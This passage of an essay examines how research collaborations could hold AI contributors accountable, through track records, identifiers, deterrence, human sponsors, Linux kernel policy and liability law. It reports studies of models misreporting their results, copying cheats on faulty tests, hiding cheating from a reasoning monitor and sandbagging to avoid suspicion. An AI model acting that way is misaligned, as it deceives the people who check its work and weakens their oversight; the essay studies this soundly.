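The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October rates of 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

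Someone deciding whether to use a model's answer needs a different number, the share of that model's answers that are wrong. This share can be calculated for some models because the firm's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures below are approximate, and the last column ignores partly correct answers.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
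|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses slightly more readily than Opus 5.5, but its answers are more reliable because it has more factual knowledge. Argon's answers are the most reliable of the three, but it gives a full answer to only about half the questions. A collaboration might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2 for suggestions that someone will review, and Argon for looking up a constant that will go unchecked.

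These records have some advantages over a physicist's reputation. They are public, every model answers the same questions, and the results don't depend on whether a referee likes the candidate. A developer could train a model on leaked questions, but Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60 per cent of its broader index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. In the knowledge test, 86 models' scores on public and private questions differed by an average of no more than 0.2 points, so leaks don't seem to explain the results.

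The test's main disadvantage is that it covers one narrow skill. A physicist's colleagues know her from the work they have used, including work she did when nobody was testing her. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

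### What the record belongs to

A physicist's reputation follows her from job to job, whereas an AI model can run in thousands of copies at once and its developer may replace it within months. Three weeks after publishing a guessing rate of 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the firm published a rate of 59 per cent for its successor. The newer model was better overall, so users could not have told from its general scores that it guessed more. GPT-6.2 Sol also left out key facts more often than its predecessor in one coding test.

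How often a model guesses also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11 per cent of the time at high effort and 4 per cent at medium effort.

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and surroundings. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) calls each running system an instance and notes that instances of one model can behave differently because of a user's instructions, hijacking by an attacker, or a malfunction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that copies of a model cheated on 7 per cent of programming tasks when they worked alone, but that 94 per cent of copies cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully.

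A useful track record for an AI system would need to specify the version, the settings, the instructions and the working conditions. Each extra detail makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it. If a collaboration checked 20 of one version's jobs each month, and the developer replaced that version after six months, the record would contain 120 jobs. Even if all of them were correct, the collaboration could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 2.5 per cent, and by then it would need to start again with the new version.

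A research group could keep using the old version of a model if the developer allowed it or had released the model for anyone to run. The group would then have an assistant with a longer record but less ability. People change too, but usually slowly enough that colleagues can learn something about what a researcher's eleventh year will be like from ten years of careful work.

### Write-ups that oversold the results

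A low rate of factual errors doesn't show that a model will describe its own research honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a better method for training language models. Human researchers had recently published one, called SDPO, that neither model had seen. The models could not use the internet, but each had 3,000 hours of processor time to test ideas.

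OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. This fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the slowdown in training that Sol's method caused and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped.

Both models reported better results than these. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance moves a score by about one point in either direction, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, so a useless method can look like a modest success. Both models' working notes show that they recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

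The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the models were cheating or confused. The distinction matters little to a colleague, because the researchers at Epoch had to check every result either way.

A physicist who did what Fable 5 did would have it on her record for years. But the developers released new models before Epoch had finished writing up the experiment. There is some reason to hold Fable 5's conduct against Fable 5.1. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 the task, it presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main novelty. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding SDPO, a method it had apparently memorised, and did not mention the source.

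These results suggest that a model's record of research conduct should be based on the logs, not on the model's own reports. They also suggest treating an earlier version's misconduct as a reason to check its successor, just as a hiring committee might examine a student more closely if they came from a laboratory with a bad history.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Because copies of a model are alike, anything colleagues learn about one copy is evidence about the rest. If a copy misreads a temperature sensor, every copy that did a similar job with similar instructions is suspect, whereas the colleagues of a physicist who made that mistake may well have read their own sensors correctly. A collaboration that had used the same model to calibrate 40 parts of its detector would have to recheck all 40.

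This also makes copies poor checks on one another. Suppose a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a kind of error. Five independent reviewers would all miss it only about once in 3,000 times (0.2<sup>5</sup>). If five copies of a model share a gap in training that makes them miss the error, they would all miss it together, so the chance is still 20 per cent. For real copies, the chance is somewhere in between, since they don't always give the same answer twice. Models from different developers would probably review each other's work better, although they may have learned some of the same mistakes from the same texts.

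Instances of a model can share reliability as well. In one of Vaid's experiments, 84 instances of Claude Opus 5.5 found a faulty test and had seen a teammate cheat to get past it. All 84 reported the fault. No collaboration could watch one newcomer face the same temptation 84 times. If the cases were independent, the results would make a cheating rate above about 3.5 per cent unlikely in that situation, but they would be much weaker evidence about behaviour in a different one.

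### Identifiers for agents

Nobody can use a track record without knowing which system did the work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes labeling an agent's outputs with an identifier that links them to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. The identifier could also carry test results and past incidents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would tie a permanent identifier to the model's version and configuration, include the identifier in every log entry, and name a person accountable for the agent.

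With such identifiers, a physicist who discovered that a certain version of an AI system misread temperature sensors could search the logs for every calibration that version had worked on. The identifiers would be useful even if nobody penalised AI systems.

Identifiers can fail, however. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that someone could steal one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that an operator could clone an agent, or replace the model behind it while keeping its name. It proposes checking an agent's identity against fingerprints of its algorithm and its behaviour.

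A larger problem is that new identities cost almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public system where anyone can register an AI agent and rate other people's. The system attracted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains (shared public ledgers) in under four months. Depending on the ledger, only 3 to 15 per cent of the registered agents had a valid file and a working service.

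The ratings were worse. The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but owners can get around this by using another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers as probable fakes of this kind. On two of the three ledgers, removing their reviews left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid rating. Making or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six US cents. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a good record may have been earned by a previous owner.

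Checking that each account belongs to a different person wouldn't solve this, because one person can run any number of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can disregard fifty endorsements from one source.

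Research collaborations are in a better position than open markets because every member already belongs to a known institute. If each agent had to be registered under an institute, fifty agents from Wuppertal would count as tools of one group rather than as fifty independent sources.

### What a model could lose

A self-interested researcher will not cheat if the gain *G* is less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is what she would lose if caught. It is hard to say what *L* would be for a model, which has no salary or career. Its developer could stop offering it, but will probably do that within a year anyway, and a session ends whether the work in it was good or bad.

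*L* also has to be a loss to whoever decides whether to cheat. If a model doesn't care about being used next month, the prospect of losing that use won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. Nobody knows whether current models care about anything in the relevant sense.

It is just as unclear what a model gains by faking a result, since it doesn't get a job or a prize for it. Models still cheat, most likely because training rewarded whatever passed the tests, and cheating sometimes did. A model that cheats out of something like habit isn't weighing *G* against *p* × *L*, so increasing *L* may have no effect.

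Economists can avoid these questions by assuming that an agent, or the person controlling it, wants to earn money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, do this in a model of agents that sell services and build up a reputation. At any point an agent can go on working honestly, or it can take what its customers have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name. What it loses is therefore only the difference between its old standing and its new one, plus the cost of restarting. In a simplified version that includes a chance of detection, honesty pays if

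*G* < *p* × (value of the old identity − value of the new one + cost of restarting)

Suppose an AI agent can restart for free under a new identity, which is worth nothing for a year and then as much as the old one. The agent then stands to lose one year of good standing. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, this deters it only from gains worth less than about five weeks of good standing. A physicist with 30 years of her career ahead of her can't start again under another name. If each year counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, as in the earlier model of reputation, she stands to lose the equivalent of 15.7 years of good standing, so the same chance of detection deters her from gains worth less than about a year and a half.

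Gatta and colleagues also show that a good reputation can tempt an agent to abuse trust. Customers entrust more to an agent with a long, excellent record, so it can take more from them, although it also has more to lose. The research equivalent would be an agent whose calibrations have been right for so long that people have stopped checking them.

### Correction and exclusion

A collaboration that can't deter an AI system can still correct it or stop using it. Neither requires the system to fear anything.

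A developer can retrain a model to stop it from inventing references, much as an engineer can replace a faulty cable in a detector. The repair reaches every copy of the new version at once, whereas retraining a careless physicist improves one person. Most collaborations cannot retrain a company's model, but they can report the fault and wait for a fix, or change the instructions, tools and memory they give the model.

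Clearing an agent's memory is sometimes enough to remove most of a bad influence, without changing the model. Vaid gave agents a new problem after they had seen a teammate cheat successfully. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had included no such example. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

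Excluding an AI system means withdrawing access, for instance by barring a certain version from calibration work. This is quicker than retraining and kinder than expelling a person, because no student loses a thesis. It works only if people can recognise the version, which may be available under several product names. As with an expelled expert, someone may later need to find out how the excluded system produced an old result, so a collaboration should keep the logs and, where it can, a copy of the model.

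A weakness of both remedies is that they begin only after somebody has found a fault. Deterrence, if it worked, would also improve work that nobody checks.

### Games with reputation and punishment

Some experiments suggest that language-model agents respond to reputations. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which gossip about agents' past conduct kept them cooperating even when it was incomplete and unreliable.

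Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported a more mixed result in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). In their game, an agent could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. Before deciding, the agent saw how the partner had treated others. The agents that did best passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to take some away from a partner, the Claude groups did better still, but the others didn't benefit.

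Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is of little use now. But the experiment shows that the same system of reputation and punishment can work with one model and fail with another. Agents in games like this also have an explicit score to pursue and can see most of what matters. An agent that calibrates a detector has no such score, and its colleagues may never find out how careful it was.

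### Cheating that survives rejection

Vaid's experiments are closer to ordinary work. More than 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, received programming problems with one faulty test each, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

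In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and shared a file of their submissions, each automatically marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a successful cheat in the file, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw these cheats, 59 went on to cheat too, even though the file marked nearly all the cheats as rejected.

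The most direct test of punishment added one line to the file, recording that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still repeated the trick, though a person who had read that a colleague was punished for it would usually hesitate to do so.

The line included both the reversal and the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to the penalty. The line also left out what the agent had lost. A specific penalty, such as losing access to the project, might have had more effect, or no effect if the agents copied the cheat mainly because it showed them working code.

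Vaid considers both explanations. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance as permission, but many also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the file taught them a method. If so, publicising a colleague's punishment could deter members of a collaboration by showing that the rules are enforced, but letting AI agents read the offending code could spread the offence by showing them how to commit it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading.

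Warnings from honest agents worked better than penalties if they came early. After a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that the system had neither accepted nor rejected. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent copied it despite the same warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet and to 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

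Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. But Vaid cites another study in which its predecessor, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A collaboration would be unwise to assume that all of a developer's models behave alike.

### Whether penalties teach honesty

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A low score for dishonesty is the closest thing a model has to a penalty. It could teach the model to be honest, or only to do whatever the grader rewards.

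The two are hard to tell apart, because an honest model and one that is out to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked as follows:

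1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts describing what the grader rewards and what another party wants, such as users or OpenAI's leaders.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders prefer honesty.
3. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same task, which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

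A model that responded only to the leaders' preferences would break the promise more often when they preferred a finished task, while a model that responded only to the grader would break it less often in that case.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Telling the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and raised them nearly seventyfold late in training.

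Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for choices with no moral content, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. On average over 14 coding tests, the model's choices matched the grader's supposed preferences more and more often as training went on. They also tried the method on a different model that had been trained to cheat on tests, and found it much more sensitive to those preferences than the original.

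These versions of o3 never went through the safety training that released models get, and the researchers tested them mainly on code. The results still matter for deterrence because they show that a model can adjust its behaviour to what it has learned about rewards. The late version was easy to deter in that limited sense. A collaboration could get the 9 per cent result instead of the 87 per cent result by convincing such a model that somebody always grades honesty.

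But this is the honesty of a researcher who fears getting caught. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing keeps a grader-pleasing model aligned with its developers' intentions when no grader is present, and that a flawed grader will lead it to produce work that only looks right. The worst job to give such a model is a cross-check that nobody repeats. Convincing it that someone always checks would also be difficult, since a capable model may notice when nobody does.

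Extra penalties may even make matters worse by teaching a model to hide its cheating. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could spot when the model was planning to cheat. When the researchers trained the model hard to avoid being flagged by the monitor, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

Højmark and colleagues also mention a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. After obtaining the correct answers without permission, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The risk of detection evidently affected how the model cheated but did not deter it from cheating.

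None of this proves that training can't produce honest models. All 84 instances of Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, possibly because the model was trained differently. But a model trained to please graders could have done the same if it had recognised the task as a test of honesty. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when told directly that the grader and the users wanted different things, treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users.

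A collaboration can compare how an agent behaves on obvious tests with how it behaves on ordinary jobs that someone later checks at random, even though it can't run experiments on the model's training. If the agent is more careful in the tests, its published record makes it look better than it is. Treating admitted failures much more leniently than concealed ones would also help, as it does with people. If an agent that honestly reports "no improvement found" scores no better than one caught inflating its results, training gives it no reason to prefer the honest report.

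### Giving AI systems something to lose

Some authors propose giving AI systems a stake they otherwise lack, most simply through a deposit. Gatta and colleagues consider an agent that must put up money and forfeits it if it misbehaves. This raises the cost of cheating even when a new identity is free, but it also raises the cost of honest work, so the agent may put less effort into its services.

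The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go much further. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They are concerned with conflict between humans and very capable AI systems, not with careless research. They argue that, as things stand, people may switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, so it has little to lose by resisting. Each side then has reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI system that could own things and rely on contracts would lose future trade by attacking.

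The argument resembles Blais's case for honesty among scientists. In both, good behaviour is worthwhile because the parties may deal with each other again. In research, this might mean that an agent earns computing time for sound calibrations and loses it for false ones.

The proposal assumes that the system wants what property can buy and that it persists. If a model has no lasting goals, the threat of losing money from an account in its name deters only the people who control the account. And if one copy of a model fabricates a calibration, it isn't clear whether to fine that copy, which may have stopped running, the thousand other copies that did nothing wrong, or next year's version. Salib and Goldstein could reply that companies own property even though their staff come and go. But a company's managers usually expect to still be there when the fine arrives, whereas a single session of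 a model will usually have ended by then.

Property would also give AI systems power. An agent that could hire people, buy computing time and sue its critics would have more ways to avoid detection and to pursue goals that nobody had checked. If AI systems came to have interests that a fine could damage, people might owe them rights whether or not that made their calibrations more accurate.

In research, the most serious difficulty is probably that a larger stake does little to deter misconduct when detection is unlikely, which is true of people as well as AI systems. Repeating more of the work would make detection more likely and would also catch honest mistakes, which no stake can deter.

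## Human sponsors who answer for AI contributions

If an AI system has nothing to lose, a human sponsor who does could answer for its work. The sponsor would agree to explain the work, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Team leaders in collaborations already answer for their groups' members in a similar way. Even when a group has several principal investigators, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration holds all of them fully responsible for the group.

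Answering for an AI system is harder than answering for a research team. A team leader may be responsible for ten people she has known for years, each with a job and a reputation to protect. If one of them fabricates a calibration, both he and she will suffer for it. An AI agent bears none of the loss, and it may produce more in a night than the team does in a month.

A sponsor's promise gives colleagues a reason to rely on the work only if she can judge it, refuse it, and lose something if it fails. She can judge some work without understanding all of it, as Traytel did with a proof checker. To refuse work, she needs time to say no and a boss who accepts her refusal. She also needs something to lose, because otherwise she could sign anything.

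### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Open-source software projects have more experience with this than physics collaborations, because they already receive many AI contributions and argue about them in public. One example is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. People who want to change the kernel send patches to maintainers, who each look after part of the code and decide which patches to accept.

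Every patch has a "Signed-off-by" line, where a person adds her name to certify that she has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own names, so anyone can see who handled it.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally make the certification it represents. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test, but it must never send anything itself.

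Under the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for extra tests or deal with human-written patches first.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces these rules to a summit in late 2025, where maintainers agreed that a human must always be accountable and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that the project adopted a formal policy in April 2026 after months of fierce debate.

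Much of the concern was about maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one person stopped reviewing memory-management code because of the hours wasted on "AI slop". Tarreau, in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, set out requirements for AI-assisted security reports so that the reports would take less work to handle.

The documents don't list penalties for signing off on bad AI code, but the kernel's maintainers have punished an institution before. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice. In 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting patches from anyone at the university, and maintainers rechecked hundreds of its earlier ones, the vast majority of which were fine. The ban was hard on innocent colleagues, but it gave other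 universities a reason to care what their staff submit.

Even an expert sponsor can miss faults that independent review catches. Hardly anyone is better qualified to sponsor Linux kernel code than Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In October 2026 he submitted ten patches to speed up reads of files that many processors use at once. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the code and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Other developers then found a fault that depended on the order of events, and Torvalds handed the work to someone who had tackled the problem before, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

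### Whether contributors disclose AI use

The kernel's first AI policy also required an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the name was meant to help developers find code a model had helped to write if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to tend to produce certain security flaws. He wasn't sure the name would ever prove useful for either purpose. In July, Brauner (2026) had the rule changed to leave out the model's name, because he thought it gave software companies free advertising.

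Maintainers dropped the line at their summit in Prague on 8 October. Jeff Layton had proposed this in July, arguing that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody knew what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document would still call for disclosure. In a related exchange on the kernel's mailing list, Brauner said that most people other than core contributors didn't disclose their use of AI.

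Another developer observed in the same discussion that nobody can prove that an undisclosed patch came from an AI system, so the rule penalises honest people. If admitting AI use delays a patch by two weeks and maintainers catch one concealment in 20, a self-interested contributor will conceal AI use unless getting caught is worse than a 40-week delay. The reply was that people who deceive maintainers lose their trust. Losing that trust could well be worse than a 40-week delay for a regular contributor, but not for someone sending a single patch. This fits Brauner's observation.

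Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the line. He replied to Layton that it was already useful for many patches in his area, because he could review them with AI in mind.

The guidelines still ask contributors to describe their AI tools, their prompts and the parts affected, so news reports that contributors no longer have to declare AI use are slightly misleading. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the critical blog LPAR, quotes an account of the summit in which maintainers agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and needn't go in the permanent log of changes. LPAR expects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether an AI system introduced them.

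The sign-off still shows who must answer for a patch, but not which model version helped write it. A collaboration should record both for each calibration.

### Bans and vouching

Most open-source projects have banned or severely restricted AI contributions because of poor quality and concerns about copyright and licensing, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024 on ethical grounds as well as for copyright and quality reasons. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025. It uses the same certificate as the kernel, but its developers argued that the copyright status of AI output was so unsettled that no contributor could honestly certify it. The kernel instead leaves that risk to the person who signs.

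Bans are as hard to enforce as disclosure rules, and honest contributors are the most likely to obey them. But bans do spare maintainers some arguments, because a maintainer who suspects AI use can reject a patch without finding a mistake in it.

Other projects pay more attention to who is contributing. Mitchell Hashimoto runs Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer. He first required contributors to disclose AI use because too many submissions looked fine but proved flawed in review, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Willison (2026) reported in February on Hashimoto's next idea, a system called Vouch. In projects that use it, newcomers can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can denounce people to block them.

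Hashimoto attributes the flood of worthless submissions to how easy contributing has become. People used to have to study the code before they could change it, which put off those who weren't serious. Service work has a similar effect in physics. Vouching replaces the lost effort of studying the code with an insider's judgement, much as an ATLAS institute hosts a group before the group applies to join.

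Projects that use Vouch can also accept one another's lists, so someone trusted in one project can automatically contribute to another. This saves work but spreads mistakes, because the second project may never look at the person's code. Each project sets its own rules for vouching, including whether people who vouch carelessly face a penalty.

Vouch is still experimental, and there seems to be no good evidence yet on whether it reduces bad contributions. It can't stop a patient attacker. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after doing more than two years of useful work and becoming one of its maintainers. Vouching for a person also doesn't guarantee that she will check what her AI agent writes later.

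### How much a sponsor can review

A sponsor who can judge any single piece of AI work may not have time to judge all of it. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

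The records that He and colleagues studied covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. By comparing developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 50 per cent to AI, so the rest of the increase may have had other causes. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

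The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
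|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers covered many of these, and by the end they looked at about 84 per cent of pull requests.

The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about automated review, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and anything that takes longer to appear. They would miss a slightly wrong calibration, for example, because a muon chamber with a position error of a fraction of a millimetre keeps delivering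 data and so attracts less attention than a software crash.

Public projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very prolific people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, the rate dropped below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

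A sponsor with too much to review could check a random sample. Suppose she needs two hours to check a calibration, so she can check about 17 in a 35-hour week. Her agent delivers 100 a week, of which five are faulty. She has a 61 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five, but an 83 per cent chance of missing any particular one. She could soon find out that the agent was unreliable, but she couldn't honestly vouch for each result.

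The kernel's maintainers are also trying automated review. Posch reports that they have secured a budget for using Meta's models, and that they run several leading models on each patch to filter out problems a model has invented. The person who signs off still answers for the patch, so she needs to know what the automated reviewers tend to miss.

### Blame without control

Sponsorship risks becoming a way to find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

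One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators still received much of the blame.

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had relied on one person to stay alert for hours when she usually had nothing to do.

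Elish's worry doesn't apply equally to all sponsors. A volunteer who sends an AI-written patch to the kernel has chosen to do so and can wait until she understands it, so it is fair to blame her if she doesn't. An engineer whose company has told everyone to double their output has much less choice about how many changes to approve. A doctoral student whose supervisor asks her to sign for the work of five agents has even less, especially if he also writes her references.

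A busy sponsor can still be at fault. Ninov's co-authors, for instance, could have checked his decay chains but didn't. If collaborations accepted a heavy workload as a complete defence, sponsors would have a reason to take on more than they could check.

Responsibility should therefore follow the decisions each person could make. The student should answer for a check she claimed to have done but hadn't, and the supervisor for giving her more than she could check. The developer should answer for faults that no user could reasonably have found. Collaborations could support this by letting sponsors refuse work without giving a reason, limiting how much each one signs for, and holding the institute responsible alongside the individual. LIGO's rule that several principal investigators are all fully responsible is a useful model, because a supervisor under it couldn't pass the whole duty to a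 student.

### Legal liability

The law already makes some people pay when AI causes harm. A doctor who carelessly follows an AI system's bad advice may have to compensate the patient, and a hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. Claiming against the company that made the system may be harder, because the patient would often have to prove that the company was careless.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must normally show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but if either is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely.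 The European Commission proposed separate rules for claims about careless use of AI but withdrew them in 2025.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who signs off on a faulty AI-written patch is not liable under it. But a company that sells a router containing that code is liable if the fault makes the router dangerous. In effect, the law makes the company a sponsor for code written by people and AI systems it has never dealt with, and gives it a reason to test that code.

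Little of this helps someone who relies on a wrong scientific result. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so if an AI agent wiped a collaboration's calibration files, neither the collaboration nor its members could claim for them. If an agent's error led physicists to report the wrong rate of Higgs decays to muons, anyone who wasted two years on a theory to explain it would have lost only time, which the directive does not cover.

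Even wrong information that hurts someone may fall outside product liability. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not in the newspaper as a physical object. Information isn't a product under the new directive either. Courts will have to decide how this applies to an AI system, which is a product that supplies information.

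In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million to settle claims that it had obtained research grants using data a technician had fabricated. The law behind those claims covers people who know that information is false or recklessly disregard whether it is. It could perhaps apply to a university that put false AI results in its grant applications without checking them, but not to one that checked them properly and missed the errors.

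For most wrong results, then, a scientific sponsor has more to fear from her colleagues than from the courts. A collaboration that wants sponsors to have a stake must create it through its own rules, for example by suspending a sponsor who signs for work she hasn't checked.

### If an AI system does the service work

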